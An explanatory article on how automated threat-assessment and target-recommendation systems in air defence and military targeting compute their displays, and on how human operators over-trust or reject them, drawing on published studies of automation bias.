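# Human reliance on automated threat assessment in military firing decisions

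## The steps from sensor to shot and where the human decides

Automated threat assessment uses computers to work out which objects picked up by military sensors are dangerous or worth attacking. On a warship the computer turns radar echoes into symbols on a screen, marks each symbol friendly, hostile or unknown, and ranks them by danger. Newer software analyzes satellite images, drone video and intelligence records to produce lists of buildings, vehicles or people to strike. In both cases a person is responsible for judging the result before anyone fires.

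That person's screen is a threat-assessment display, which shows detected objects together with a computed identity, a danger ranking or a recommended action. Each symbol represents a track, the computer's running record of one object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The identity is based partly on IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations but leaves the formal decision to a person. A target-recommendation system is a decision-support system that proposes people, buildings or objects to attack.

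Air defence was the first field to automate the steps from sensor to shot. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, describe gun crews who looked and listened for aircraft and fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so from the mid-1950s commanders wanted to pick the best-placed unit and have it fire one missile, or at most two, at each incoming bomber. Computers at first shared data, then began to recommend which weapon should engage which threat. The Patriot missile system, introduced in the early 1980s, had decision-making logic built into the weapon itself.

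Software for finding targets on the ground followed much later. The Pentagon's best-known effort, Project Maven, began in 2017. By March 2026, the US military was using the resulting Maven Smart System in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the system let 20 people in one Army corps do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

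Officials who defend this speed point to the person at the end of the process. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," the US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. That may well describe the procedure correctly, but it leaves open how much the person is still deciding. The central question is therefore when a formal human approval stops being a decision.

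### The steps of an attack

Militaries call the sequence from first detection to destroyed target a kill chain, because a break at any link stops the attack. Bath (2024), describing the combat systems of US warships, divides it into three stages (detect, control, engage), while *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) lists 28 functions. Eight steps are enough to follow an attack: detect, track, identify, rank, assign a weapon, approve, fire, assess.

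*Chapter 1 Introduction*, a US Navy course text for student officers on the Federation of American Scientists' site, illustrates every step except ranking. On a cruiser off a hostile coast at two in the morning, the student plays the tactical action officer, who controls the ship's weapons when the captain is absent. In the detection step, a receiver picks up a radar signal, compares it with a stored library of known radars and draws a line on the screen in the direction it came from. The ship's own radars then supply range, altitude, course and speed, and the contact becomes a track. Meanwhile, the receiver identifies the signal as coming from a type of enemy attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles.

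Then the aircraft's radar stops sweeping and fixes on a single target, which usually precedes a launch. The officer judges that this shows hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the force's orders on when and against whom it may fire. This is the only aircraft in the sky; if there were several, the officer would also have to decide which to deal with first. The officer picks a surface-to-air missile, the computer calculates where it will meet the aircraft, and the officer authorises the launch. Guidance commands steer the missile in flight. Afterwards, the defending force's radar tracks the aircraft falling into the sea, and the receiver stops detecting the aircraft's signals. These observations are the basis for assessing whether the shot worked.

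Computers already do most of this in modern forces. Sensors gather the evidence for the assessment, though a person often has to interpret it. Detection, tracking and the prediction of where a target will go run automatically, as the Federation of American Scientists text explains. The computer also proposes an identity based on signals, speed, height and route, which an operator can usually change. Ranking threats and assigning weapons are routine computer functions too. A US Navy specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, has a standard heading for "threat evaluation and threat-to-weapon pairing" after tracking. Machines also steer guided missiles after launch.

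Forces mostly keep the remaining step, approval, for a person. The reason is policy more than engineering, since a system such as Patriot can complete an engagement without a separate approval. Johnson and colleagues note that functions carrying more decision risk often need a human. Approval comes late in their list, where "Verify Rules of Engagement" is function 21 and "Issue Order" is function 22. The functions overlap and repeat, so the list is not a strict sequence, but whoever gives the order relies on some twenty earlier results, and computers may have produced nearly all of them.

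### Four functions that a computer can take over separately

A ship like this is partly automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work of any such system into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

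On the cruiser, the gathering stage includes sweeping the radar and sending the IFF query. Analysis includes matching a signal to a library, computing a course and assigning an identity. The third stage, choosing an action, includes proposing a particular missile against a particular track, and the fourth, carrying it out, includes launching and steering the missile. A navy can automate the first two stages almost completely, let the computer make suggestions in the third, and require a key for the fourth that only an officer may turn.

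People who call such a system "only advisory" are talking about the last two functions. The officer with the key sees a labeled symbol and may never see the raw radar echo behind it. If the label is wrong, even a careful decision will rest on a mistaken identification of the aircraft.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan's well-known ten-step scale, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, covers choosing an action and carrying it out. The right-hand column adds the closest everyday names.

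| Level | Who does what | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator works without help | Human in the loop |
| 2 | The computer lists all possible actions | Human in the loop |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few | Human in the loop |
| 4 | The computer suggests one action | Human in the loop |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Human in the loop |
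| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Human on the loop |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the operator | Human out of the loop |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the operator on request | Human out of the loop |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether the operator hears of it | Human out of the loop |
| 10 | The computer acts and takes no account of the operator | Human out of the loop |

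The largest change on the scale is from level 5, where the system fires only if the operator approves, to level 6, where it fires unless the operator stops it.

### In, on and out of the loop

"The loop" is a loose term. DiNapoli notes in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that legal scholars have used it interchangeably with an algorithmic decision-making process. Officers tend to associate it with the "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle popularized by the US Air Force strategist John Boyd. For weapons, the usual definitions follow Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, the machine delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and attacks while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and attacks without any human input.

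Suppose an unknown aircraft appears 200 kilometres from the ship, flying towards it at 250 metres a second, and does not answer the IFF query. At that speed it would reach the ship in a little over 13 minutes. Under all three arrangements, the computer first builds the track, computes an identity, moves the aircraft to the top of the danger list and pairs it with a missile.

With a human in the loop, the display recommends an attack, but no missile is fired until an officer authorises it. Before deciding, the officer can call the aircraft on the radio, look up civil flights, ask another ship what its radar shows, or wake the captain.

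With a human on the loop, the display shows that the ship will fire in, say, 20 seconds. The officer can make the same checks if there is time, and can press a button to stop the launch. If the officer is busy with a second track and doesn't press it, the ship fires. Navies accept this because an incoming missile that crosses the horizon 27 kilometres away at 300 metres a second arrives in 90 seconds, and several may come together.

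When the human is out of the loop, someone has already put the ship into an automatic engagement mode, in which the weapon fires at any track that meets preset conditions. The aircraft meets them, the missile launches, and the officer finds out from the display. People made their decisions when they wrote the conditions and when they switched the mode on, possibly hours before the aircraft took off. Hawley and colleagues, following Sheridan, call this trading control, as opposed to sharing it. A Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic has handed the engagement over, and the difficult judgement is when to do that and when to take it back.

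The three names do not rank the arrangements by safety. An automatic mode that fires only at objects moving at missile speed, in an empty sea, may endanger fewer bystanders than an approval procedure that looks careful but relies on wrong identifications. Official categories do not match the names either. The US military defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition, quoted in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers both the on-the-loop and the out-of-the-loop ship. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

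The vocabulary of autonomous weapons fits target-recommendation systems worst because people devised it for flying munitions. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that selects targets and directs weapons should count as an autonomous weapon system once it can do so without further human intervention. They would look for the lethal decision in the software that commands the drone.

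### Trusting the display too much or too little

Under any arrangement, the officer can rely too much or too little on the machine. Automation bias means following an automated output more than its reliability warrants. For example, an officer whose display has been right for months might stop checking the altitude readout beside it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated output that should have been followed. After three false alarms in one night, an officer might dismiss a fourth alarm that is real.

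*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the officer fires at an airliner because the display marks it hostile. An omission error is failing to act because the automation raised no alert, as when an attack aircraft approaches under a friendly symbol and the officer does nothing, although a lookout has reported missiles under its wings.

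Not every such error comes from bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term applies only when the person could have checked evidence against the machine. An officer who had no other evidence was therefore mistaken without being biased. They call the bias weak if the person never looked at the contrary evidence and strong if the person saw it and followed the machine anyway. They also exclude people whose workload or deadline made checking impossible, and blame the wrongful use of the system instead.

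Kahn and colleagues define automation bias more broadly and treat time pressure and workload as factors that can worsen it. The narrower definition seems more useful for military cases because it separates two failures that need different remedies. Training might help an officer who could have checked the system's assessment and did not, but it will not help one who had only four seconds.

### What an approval needs in order to be a decision

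Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and supporter of autonomous weapons, wrote that oversight would fail "if the human operator were merely a rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch, which wants to ban such weapons, cites that remark and classes a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is very limited, even with a human nominally on the loop. Both therefore agree that a person's presence does not by itself ensure effective oversight, but neither specifies how much supervision is needed.

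One workable test is whether the person could have refused for a reason not already included in the computer's assessment. On the cruiser, the officer needs evidence from outside the computed picture, such as a radio reply or a flight schedule, and enough time to consult it. The officer must also be free to refuse without first proving the machine wrong. Even if one of these conditions is missing, the procedure can go ahead unchanged, with the same key and the same signature in the log.

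Time is the easiest of these to quantify. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 with them. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds, though this is not how long an approval takes, because many people share the work and processing a target is not the same as striking it. But Manson also reports that the ability to cross-check is eroding. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes critics making much the same complaint at a Washington hearing that September.

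The crew of a ship under missile attack has little choice about how fast to decide, because it must act before the missile arrives. A force working through a list of buildings could often spend ten minutes on each approval, if it were willing to strike fewer buildings or employ more people to check them.

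## How a threat-assessment display is computed

The symbol an officer sees is calculated in several stages. Each stage treats the previous result as correct, so an early error usually reaches the screen as a normal-looking symbol. Militaries keep the settings of their working systems secret, but published designs explain the methods well enough to show where each stage can fail.

### From echoes to tracks

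A search radar sends out pulses while its antenna turns, and measures the direction and distance of whatever reflects them. A single echo gives only a position, so the computer links echoes from successive sweeps into a track, from which it calculates the object's speed and course. To extend a track, it predicts where the object should be at the next sweep and looks for an echo near that point. An echo that fits no existing track starts a new one.

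The radar measurements behind the symbol are imprecise. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) gives typical figures for a long-range search radar: one update every 10 seconds, a distance error of 100 to 500 metres and a direction error of 0.5 to 2 degrees. The aircraft in the earlier example, 200 kilometres from the ship and flying at 250 metres a second, moves 2.5 kilometres between two sweeps, but a direction error of one degree shifts its apparent position by about 3.5 kilometres. The computer therefore has to smooth over many sweeps, and at first it may treat a real turn as noise. Short-range radars update at least every second, with errors of 5 to 20 metres in distance and 0.1 degrees in direction. Many search radars do not measure height, so the height on the screen has to come from another radar or from the aircraft's transponder.

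Merging data from several sensors reduces random errors like these but does not remove a constant one. If a ship's radar points one degree off true, every aircraft it detects at 200 kilometres appears 3.5 kilometres from where a second ship's radar places it. The software may then show one aircraft as two, but if its designers loosen the matching rule to prevent that, it may treat two separate aircraft as a single one.

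Tracks can also swap identities. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, describes an enemy aircraft and a civilian one whose tracks cross. Once they separate, the computer may be unable to distinguish them, and if it keeps the old labels, it may mark the civilian aircraft as hostile. Farrell proposes giving both tracks the same uncertain identity until new evidence arrives. If a later observation shows that one aircraft is civilian, the computer can infer that the other is the enemy. This saves time, but if the computer misidentifies one aircraft, it will also misidentify the other.

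Gaps in tracking cause a similar problem. When a track disappears and another appears nearby, the software has to determine whether they belong to the same object. If it joins them, the new track inherits the old one's history, including its point of origin and any earlier assessment of its intent, even if the tracks belong to different objects.

### Assigning an identity

An aircraft's position and speed do not show whose it is. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains that in civil air traffic control, a transponder reply adds the aircraft's identity and altitude to its track on the screen. Military IFF works similarly. A valid coded reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a working transponder may be switched off or set to the wrong code, and civilian aircraft do not carry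 the military codes.

*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, illustrates the difference with invented figures. Friendly aircraft answer the query 60% of the time, and hostile aircraft produce a positive reply 10% of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 aircraft, of which 100 are hostile. Then 90 hostile aircraft and 360 friendly ones give no reply, so a silent aircraft has a 20% chance of being hostile, double the 10% chance before the query.

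The computer therefore adds other evidence, such as speed, height, heading and distance from the nearest civil air corridor. Many combat systems do this with if-then rules, which are quick to run and easy to inspect. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, objects that such rules give definite answers from uncertain data. A rule can also fail outside the conditions it was written for. One that marks any low aircraft descending towards the ship as hostile might work in mid-ocean, but near a coastal airport it would also mark airliners coming in to land. Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's fatal friendly-fire shootdowns in the two Gulf wars to misclassification of this general kind.

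The main alternative is to weigh the evidence by probability. Ralston uses four sources (IFF, visual sighting, automatic recognition of the aircraft type, and a shared data network), which together can produce 54 combinations of results. For each combination, the computer calculates how much more likely those results are if the aircraft is hostile than if it is friendly. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, describe a prototype, based on a draft NATO standard, that also combines local and remote identification data. It recommends an identity and gives the operator an explanation.

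More sources help if they are independent. In Ralston's example, a four-source system that correctly labels half of the hostile aircraft also mislabels about 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile. Adding three mediocre sources cuts that to about 0.2%. But the label on the data network may come from another ship's unanswered IFF query. If the computer counts the same missing reply twice, the 20% in the example above rises to 36% without any new information about the aircraft.

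Contradictory sources can produce an even odder result. Suppose one sensor gives 99% to an airliner and 1% to a fighter, while another gives 99% to a drone and 1% to a fighter. Two standard methods of combining evidence multiply the figures for each option and then rescale the products to add up to 100%. The airliner and the drone each get zero because each has a 0% from one sensor. The fighter gets 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which rescales to 100% because it is the only nonzero product.

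Farrell illustrates this with two doctors who each put the chance of a stroke at 1%, but whose combined diagnoses make it certain. Farrell's preferred method would leave the fighter at 0.01% and assign the remaining 99.99% to something outside both sensors' lists of possibilities. Much of the problem comes from the zeros, though. If each sensor had given 1% instead of zero to the other's top choice, ordinary multiplication would have put the fighter at about 0.5%.

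A number on the display may be sensible without being a probability. Hammond's prototype uses weights of belief, and some of the weight can be left unassigned. Suppose an officer is 70 to 90% confident that an aircraft will launch a weapon when its fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons, is active. The officer's belief becomes 0.7 for a launch, 0.1 against, and 0.2 unassigned. Someone who sees only the 0.7 on a screen could easily mistake it for a 70% chance of a launch.

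### Ranking the tracks and proposing a weapon

Once tracks have identities, the computer sorts them by danger. A common measure is the closest point of approach, the point at which an aircraft will be nearest to the ship if neither changes course or speed. Suppose the aircraft 200 kilometres away is on course to pass 20 kilometres from the ship. It will reach its closest point after 199 kilometres, or 796 seconds. Hammond then adds the 80 seconds it would need to turn there and fly straight at the ship, which gives a "time before hit" of 876 seconds. A pilot who turned towards the ship immediately would arrive sooner, after 800 seconds.

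Designers usually combine several such measures. Roux and van Vuuren warn that people in the military field often add quantities with different units. Their own simpler models avoid this by first converting each measure to a value between 0 and 1. A formula in that style, with weights invented for illustration, could look like this:

score = 0.4 × urgency + 0.3 × direction + 0.3 × IFF

Urgency falls from 1 to 0 as the time before hit rises from 0 to 20 minutes. Direction is the cosine of the angle between the aircraft's course and the line to the ship, so an aircraft flying straight at the ship gets 1. IFF is 1 for no reply and 0 for a valid friendly reply.

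The aircraft gets 0.27 for urgency, 0.995 for direction and 1 for IFF, which gives it a score of 0.71. Eight minutes later, with its course and speed unchanged, its urgency is 0.67 and its score is 0.86. With a valid IFF reply, the two scores would have been 0.41 and 0.56.

An airliner with a broken transponder would get the same 0.86 on that route. The score measures how well the track fits the designer's criteria, not the probability that the aircraft will attack, and the designer could change it by adjusting the weights.

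A ground battery that defends several sites also needs to combine an aircraft's threats to each site into one score. Roux and van Vuuren multiply the aircraft's threat value for each site by that site's priority, then add the results. This can rank a real attack too low. An aircraft diving on a site that has 10% of the total priority, and threatening no other site, scores at most 0.1, while one that poses a mild threat of 0.3 to every site scores 0.3. This is one reason it is useful that their design also has simple alarms, for example when an aircraft enters a prohibited zone or abruptly changes speed. They also propose a more realistic model, which estimates the probability that an aircraft will attack, hit and destroy a given site, but they admit that the detailed knowledge of enemy weapons and tactics it needs is hard to get.

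Proposing a weapon is mostly geometry by comparison. In the patent *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment*, when a threat score exceeds a set level, the computer runs a trial calculation of where each available interceptor or missile could meet the target. It then lists the weapons by shortest time to intercept. The calculation is as precise for an airliner as for an attacking aircraft. For example, if an aircraft 80 kilometres away flies straight at the ship at 250 metres a second, a missile averaging 1,000 metres a second would meet it after 64 seconds, 64 kilometres from the ship.

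### The cues that naval officers use

One way to set the weights in a scoring formula is to ask experienced people. The US Navy funded such research after two failures in the late 1980s, when the USS *Vincennes* took a harmless aircraft for a threat and the USS *Stark* failed to recognise a real one. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles.

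The researchers identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13. They worked out the weight of each from how often and how early people consulted it. The six most important, in order, were:

1. the country the aircraft probably came from
2. its IFF response
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. its distance from a civil air route
6. its radar emissions

Speed and closest point of approach were among the 18 factors but not in the top six. These officers apparently gave more weight to what an aircraft was than to how soon it would arrive, roughly the opposite of the invented formula above.

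They first guessed the type of aircraft, and that guess determined which cues they checked and what values they expected. They gave an aircraft a lower threat rating when it matched those expectations. When a cue did not fit, they kept the guess and interpreted the cue to fit it, offering an explanation in about 36% of such cases. The studies found no sign that anyone changed their guess about the type of aircraft because of conflicting data. However, a single unexpected value on an important cue could change the threat rating.

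Liebhaber and Feher describe a program based on these findings. It rates each track from 1 to 7, starting from a baseline for the assumed type of aircraft and adjusting it for each cue. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The aircraft in the running example flies at about 486 knots, a normal cruising speed for an airliner.

The program's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, and it rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones. These results are encouraging, but the correlation measures agreement with officers, not accuracy. If experienced people share a mistaken habit, a program modelled on them will probably score well for repeating it.

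The officers were wary of numerical ratings, which they thought implied more precision than a judgement of threat could have. Liebhaber and Feher therefore recommended the words high, medium and low, with bars beside them to show which facts raised or lowered the rating. An officer could then see, for instance, that most of a high rating came from speed, but not how many aircraft with the same rating turn out to be hostile.

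### How often a flagged track is hostile

The share of flagged tracks that are hostile depends on the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that are hostile. Suppose a system follows 500 tracks, of which 5 are hostile and 495 are harmless, and it flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the harmless ones. On average it will flag 4.75 hostile tracks and 9.9 harmless ones, so about 32% of the flagged tracks (4.75 of 14.65) will be hostile.

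Now suppose that 50 of the 500 tracks are hostile and the system is exactly as good as before.

| | 5 hostile tracks | 50 hostile tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks flagged | 4.75 | 47.5 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 9.9 | 9 |
| Chance that a flagged track is hostile | 32% | 84% |

The same symbol is now right five times out of six instead of one time in three. An officer who learned to trust it during a large raid may keep trusting it on a quiet day, when most flags are false. The arithmetic also applies to software that searches images and databases for targets.

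A large raid makes each flag more likely to be correct, but it hardly reduces the number of harmless aircraft flagged. Friendly aircraft often fly at the same time as the attackers. On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. All six crew members survived. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had probably shot them down, so this evidence does not support blaming a ground battery's display.

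### The probability at which firing looks rational

Whether 32% is enough to fire depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, C_false the cost of shooting down a harmless aircraft, and C_miss the cost of letting a hostile one through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the aircraft is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is therefore the cheaper choice when

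p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a commander judges a missed missile to be four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold for firing is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. On the day with 5 hostile tracks, each flagged track has a 32% chance of being hostile, which is above the threshold, so firing is "rational" even though each target is probably harmless. The commander would fire at about ten harmless aircraft to stop about five hostile ones. If the commander judges a wrong shot to be four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 80%. With the same equipment, the ship would then hold fire on the quiet day and shoot during the large raid.

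Ralston derives a more general version for five labels, from "hostile" through three kinds of "unknown" to "friend". Only "hostile" normally leads straight to an attack. The main example uses arbitrary penalties for errors, with the largest for shooting a friend. Under these penalties, the computer must be about 90% certain that an aircraft is hostile before labeling it "hostile". If nine aircraft in ten are friends, the system labels only 13% of hostile aircraft "hostile" and another 65% "unknown-assume enemy". In return, it labels just 0.06% of friends "hostile".

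If 99 aircraft in 100 are friends, the same system should never label anything hostile, because even when all four sources return their most hostile result, the aircraft has only a 73% chance of being an enemy. Ralston suggests that friends could make up this large a share after several days of a successful air campaign, when few enemy aircraft are still flying. An automatic rule set on the first day could be badly wrong by then.

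The two-way formula compares firing now with not firing at all, but the best choice may be to wait and find out more. A ship with 13 minutes available can radio the aircraft, and the answer may move p well away from the threshold in either direction. Ralston's three "unknown" labels allow for waiting. When a missile is 90 seconds away, the ship may be unable to wait. The formula also omits the loss of a missile that the ship fires at a harmless aircraft and may need for the next track.

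The weights given to the two kinds of error are also a weak point. Ralston accepts that they will depend heavily on the subjective judgement of commanders, who must weigh the lives of an airliner's passengers against those of a ship's crew. If a commander whose ship has just been hit decides that a miss is eight times as bad as a wrong shot, rather than four, the threshold for engaging drops from 20% to 11%. A display that shows only "engage" would not reveal this change.

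The p in this inequality has to be a real probability, so nobody can sensibly replace it with the 0.86 from the scoring formula or a belief weight of 0.7. To turn a flag into a probability, an officer needs the system's two error rates and the base rate, but the screen rarely shows the base rate. In 1992, drawing on interviews with air-defence officers, researchers recommended that displays use base rates to show how typical an event was. Liebhaber and Feher repeat that recommendation in their review, but none of their seven guidelines for a threat display includes it. Ralston complains that assumptions about the ratio of friends to enemies are often "hidden" inside identification procedures.

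Adding the number to the screen would be harder than it sounds. Ralston expects intelligence staff to estimate it in advance, but it can change within an hour. It also depends on which tracks one counts. If five of the 500 aircraft across a region are hostile, the figure is 1%, but if four of those five are among the ten aircraft flying low towards the ship, the relevant figure is 40%.

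## Why operators trust or reject the display, and what experiments show

The display rarely shows how often its flags are right, so operators must judge for themselves how much to trust it. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people make this judgment, at first mostly with pilots and students. Experiments on military targeting are newer and seem to contradict one another. In one, people deferred to random advice most of the time. In another, labels on a video made no detectable difference, and in a third, soldiers preferred intelligence from a human officer.

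Whether someone trusts a machine too much depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose an officer and a computer each judge whether a track is hostile, half of all tracks are hostile, and their mistakes are independent. The officer is right 72% of the time and the computer 90%. When they disagree, the chance that the officer is right is

(0.72 × 0.10) / (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90) = 22%

so the officer should usually give way. If the computer were right only half the time, the same calculation would give 72%, and the officer should hold firm. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate. But the officer seldom knows either figure, and both can change with the weather, the distance and the type of aircraft.

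### Why people follow a machine too readily

The oldest explanation for why operators rely on the display is that it saves effort. Checking a label means opening another window, comparing an altitude with a flight plan or calling another ship, and people tend to avoid mental work that seems unnecessary. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka therefore described automation bias as a shortcut in which the machine's cue replaces a proper search for information. Jovchevski and colleagues explain that, on this account, operators can rely on the computer without having a high opinion of it.

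Other researchers think people defer because they believe the machine knows more than they do. That belief would explain why an operator sees contrary evidence and still follows the display, while a wish to save effort would explain why an operator never looks at the evidence. Skitka's experiments gave some support to both explanations. When all the data were easy to see, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people followed its wrong advice. In a later experiment this belief was only a weak predictor, and Skitka's team concluded that effort and attention matter more when information is harder to get.

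Divided attention makes both problems worse. An operator following six tracks and two radio channels will probably check the automation least where it seems to be working well. But in a review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Removing an operator's other duties would therefore help only partly.

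It is also hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, working for the Royal Air Force, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Operators supervising a good display are similarly watching for a wrong or missing alert, and weeks may pass without one. Their lapses in attention mainly produce omission errors.

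Operators may also follow the display to lessen their guilt. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, call this "moral buffering". An officer who kills the wrong people after following a machine can put some of the blame on the machine and on the commanders who authorised its use, instead of bearing it alone. This is plausible, but Dobos and colleagues did not test it. Fear of blame might also lead an operator to hold fire even when the display correctly recommends an attack, because research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?* shows that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

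### How a better aid can leave more errors uncaught

If people check less as a machine improves, some of the improvement disappears. Lyell and Coiera found that participants made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy went up and down. The arithmetic is simple:

uncaught errors = labels × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Improving a display can increase the number of errors that get through if operators stop checking it, as some invented figures show. A mediocre display mislabels 10 tracks in every 100, and its operators, who have learned to be careful, catch 80% of the mistakes, so 2 get through. An improved display mislabels only 3 in 100, but its operators have stopped checking and catch just 20%, so 2.4 get through. A test of the software alone would show a large gain because it would not measure how many mistakes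 the operators catch.

This effect is limited because, at worst, operators miss every error. Even then, any display in this example that mislabels fewer than 2 tracks in 100 beats the mediocre one.

Careful operators also sometimes overrule correct labels, which adds to the mistakes from uncaught machine errors. Suppose the first crew overrules 5% of its 90 correct labels. That adds 4.5 mistakes and brings its total to 6.5. If the second crew overrules only 0.5% of its 97 correct labels, its total is about 2.9. A force that judges the displays only by total mistakes should prefer the improved one.

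But the two crews also make different kinds of mistakes. Tired or overcautious officers mostly misjudge one track at a time. A faulty identification rule, like the earlier one that flagged landing airliners, can mislabel a whole day's traffic, and a crew that has stopped checking may not notice the pattern.

### Why people reject good advice

Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore a machine. On the quiet day in the earlier example, about two flags in three were false, so a crew that dismissed every flag would usually be right but would miss all the hostile aircraft.

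People can also lose trust in a machine after seeing it fail once or twice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which people avoided an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it outperformed human judgement. Dobos and colleagues add that people may keep relying on their eyes because they have done so all their lives, even if they accept that the software is probably accurate.

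High stakes may strengthen this reluctance. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal and ethical scholars often overlook research in which people hesitate to rely on machines when the risks are high, and assume that people will approve an AI's targets without scrutiny.

### The early experiments

In a classic flight simulator study, Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots an engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% did so despite contrary cockpit indicators, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) then tested students on a simpler flying task. Students without a computer aid monitored better than those with a very reliable but imperfect one. The aided students missed events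 that the computer did not flag, and followed wrong advice that contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen participants match weapons to targets in a command-post simulation. Some forms of automation only organised the information, while others recommended a choice. Participants decided faster with reliable automation. But when a generally reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell further if the aid recommended choices than if it only organised information. With a less reliable aid, both kinds of support harmed performance when they failed. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee good recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

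Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a version of IFF for individual soldiers. Their simulated aid recognised friends with working transponders and returned "unknown" for everyone else, including friends whose transponders had failed. Half of the 24 participants were told how reliable the "unknown" response was, and their willingness to shoot followed the aid's actual reliability more closely than the other half's did. Threat displays usually omit such reliability figures, and few studies have directly tested the effect of providing them.

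These experiments established that people can rely on a machine badly in both directions. But the samples were small, and few participants were soldiers.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports drone-strike simulations with civilians, first 135 students and then 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

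When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3% of their identifications and the online adults reversed 67.3%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answers. The students' initial identifications were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The online adults' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike, so the result is hard to attribute to people treating the task as a game.

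The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that answered through a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. People's opinion of the robot's ability mattered more. The online group rated its skill at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves reversed their decisions more often. This supports the belief account of automation bias.

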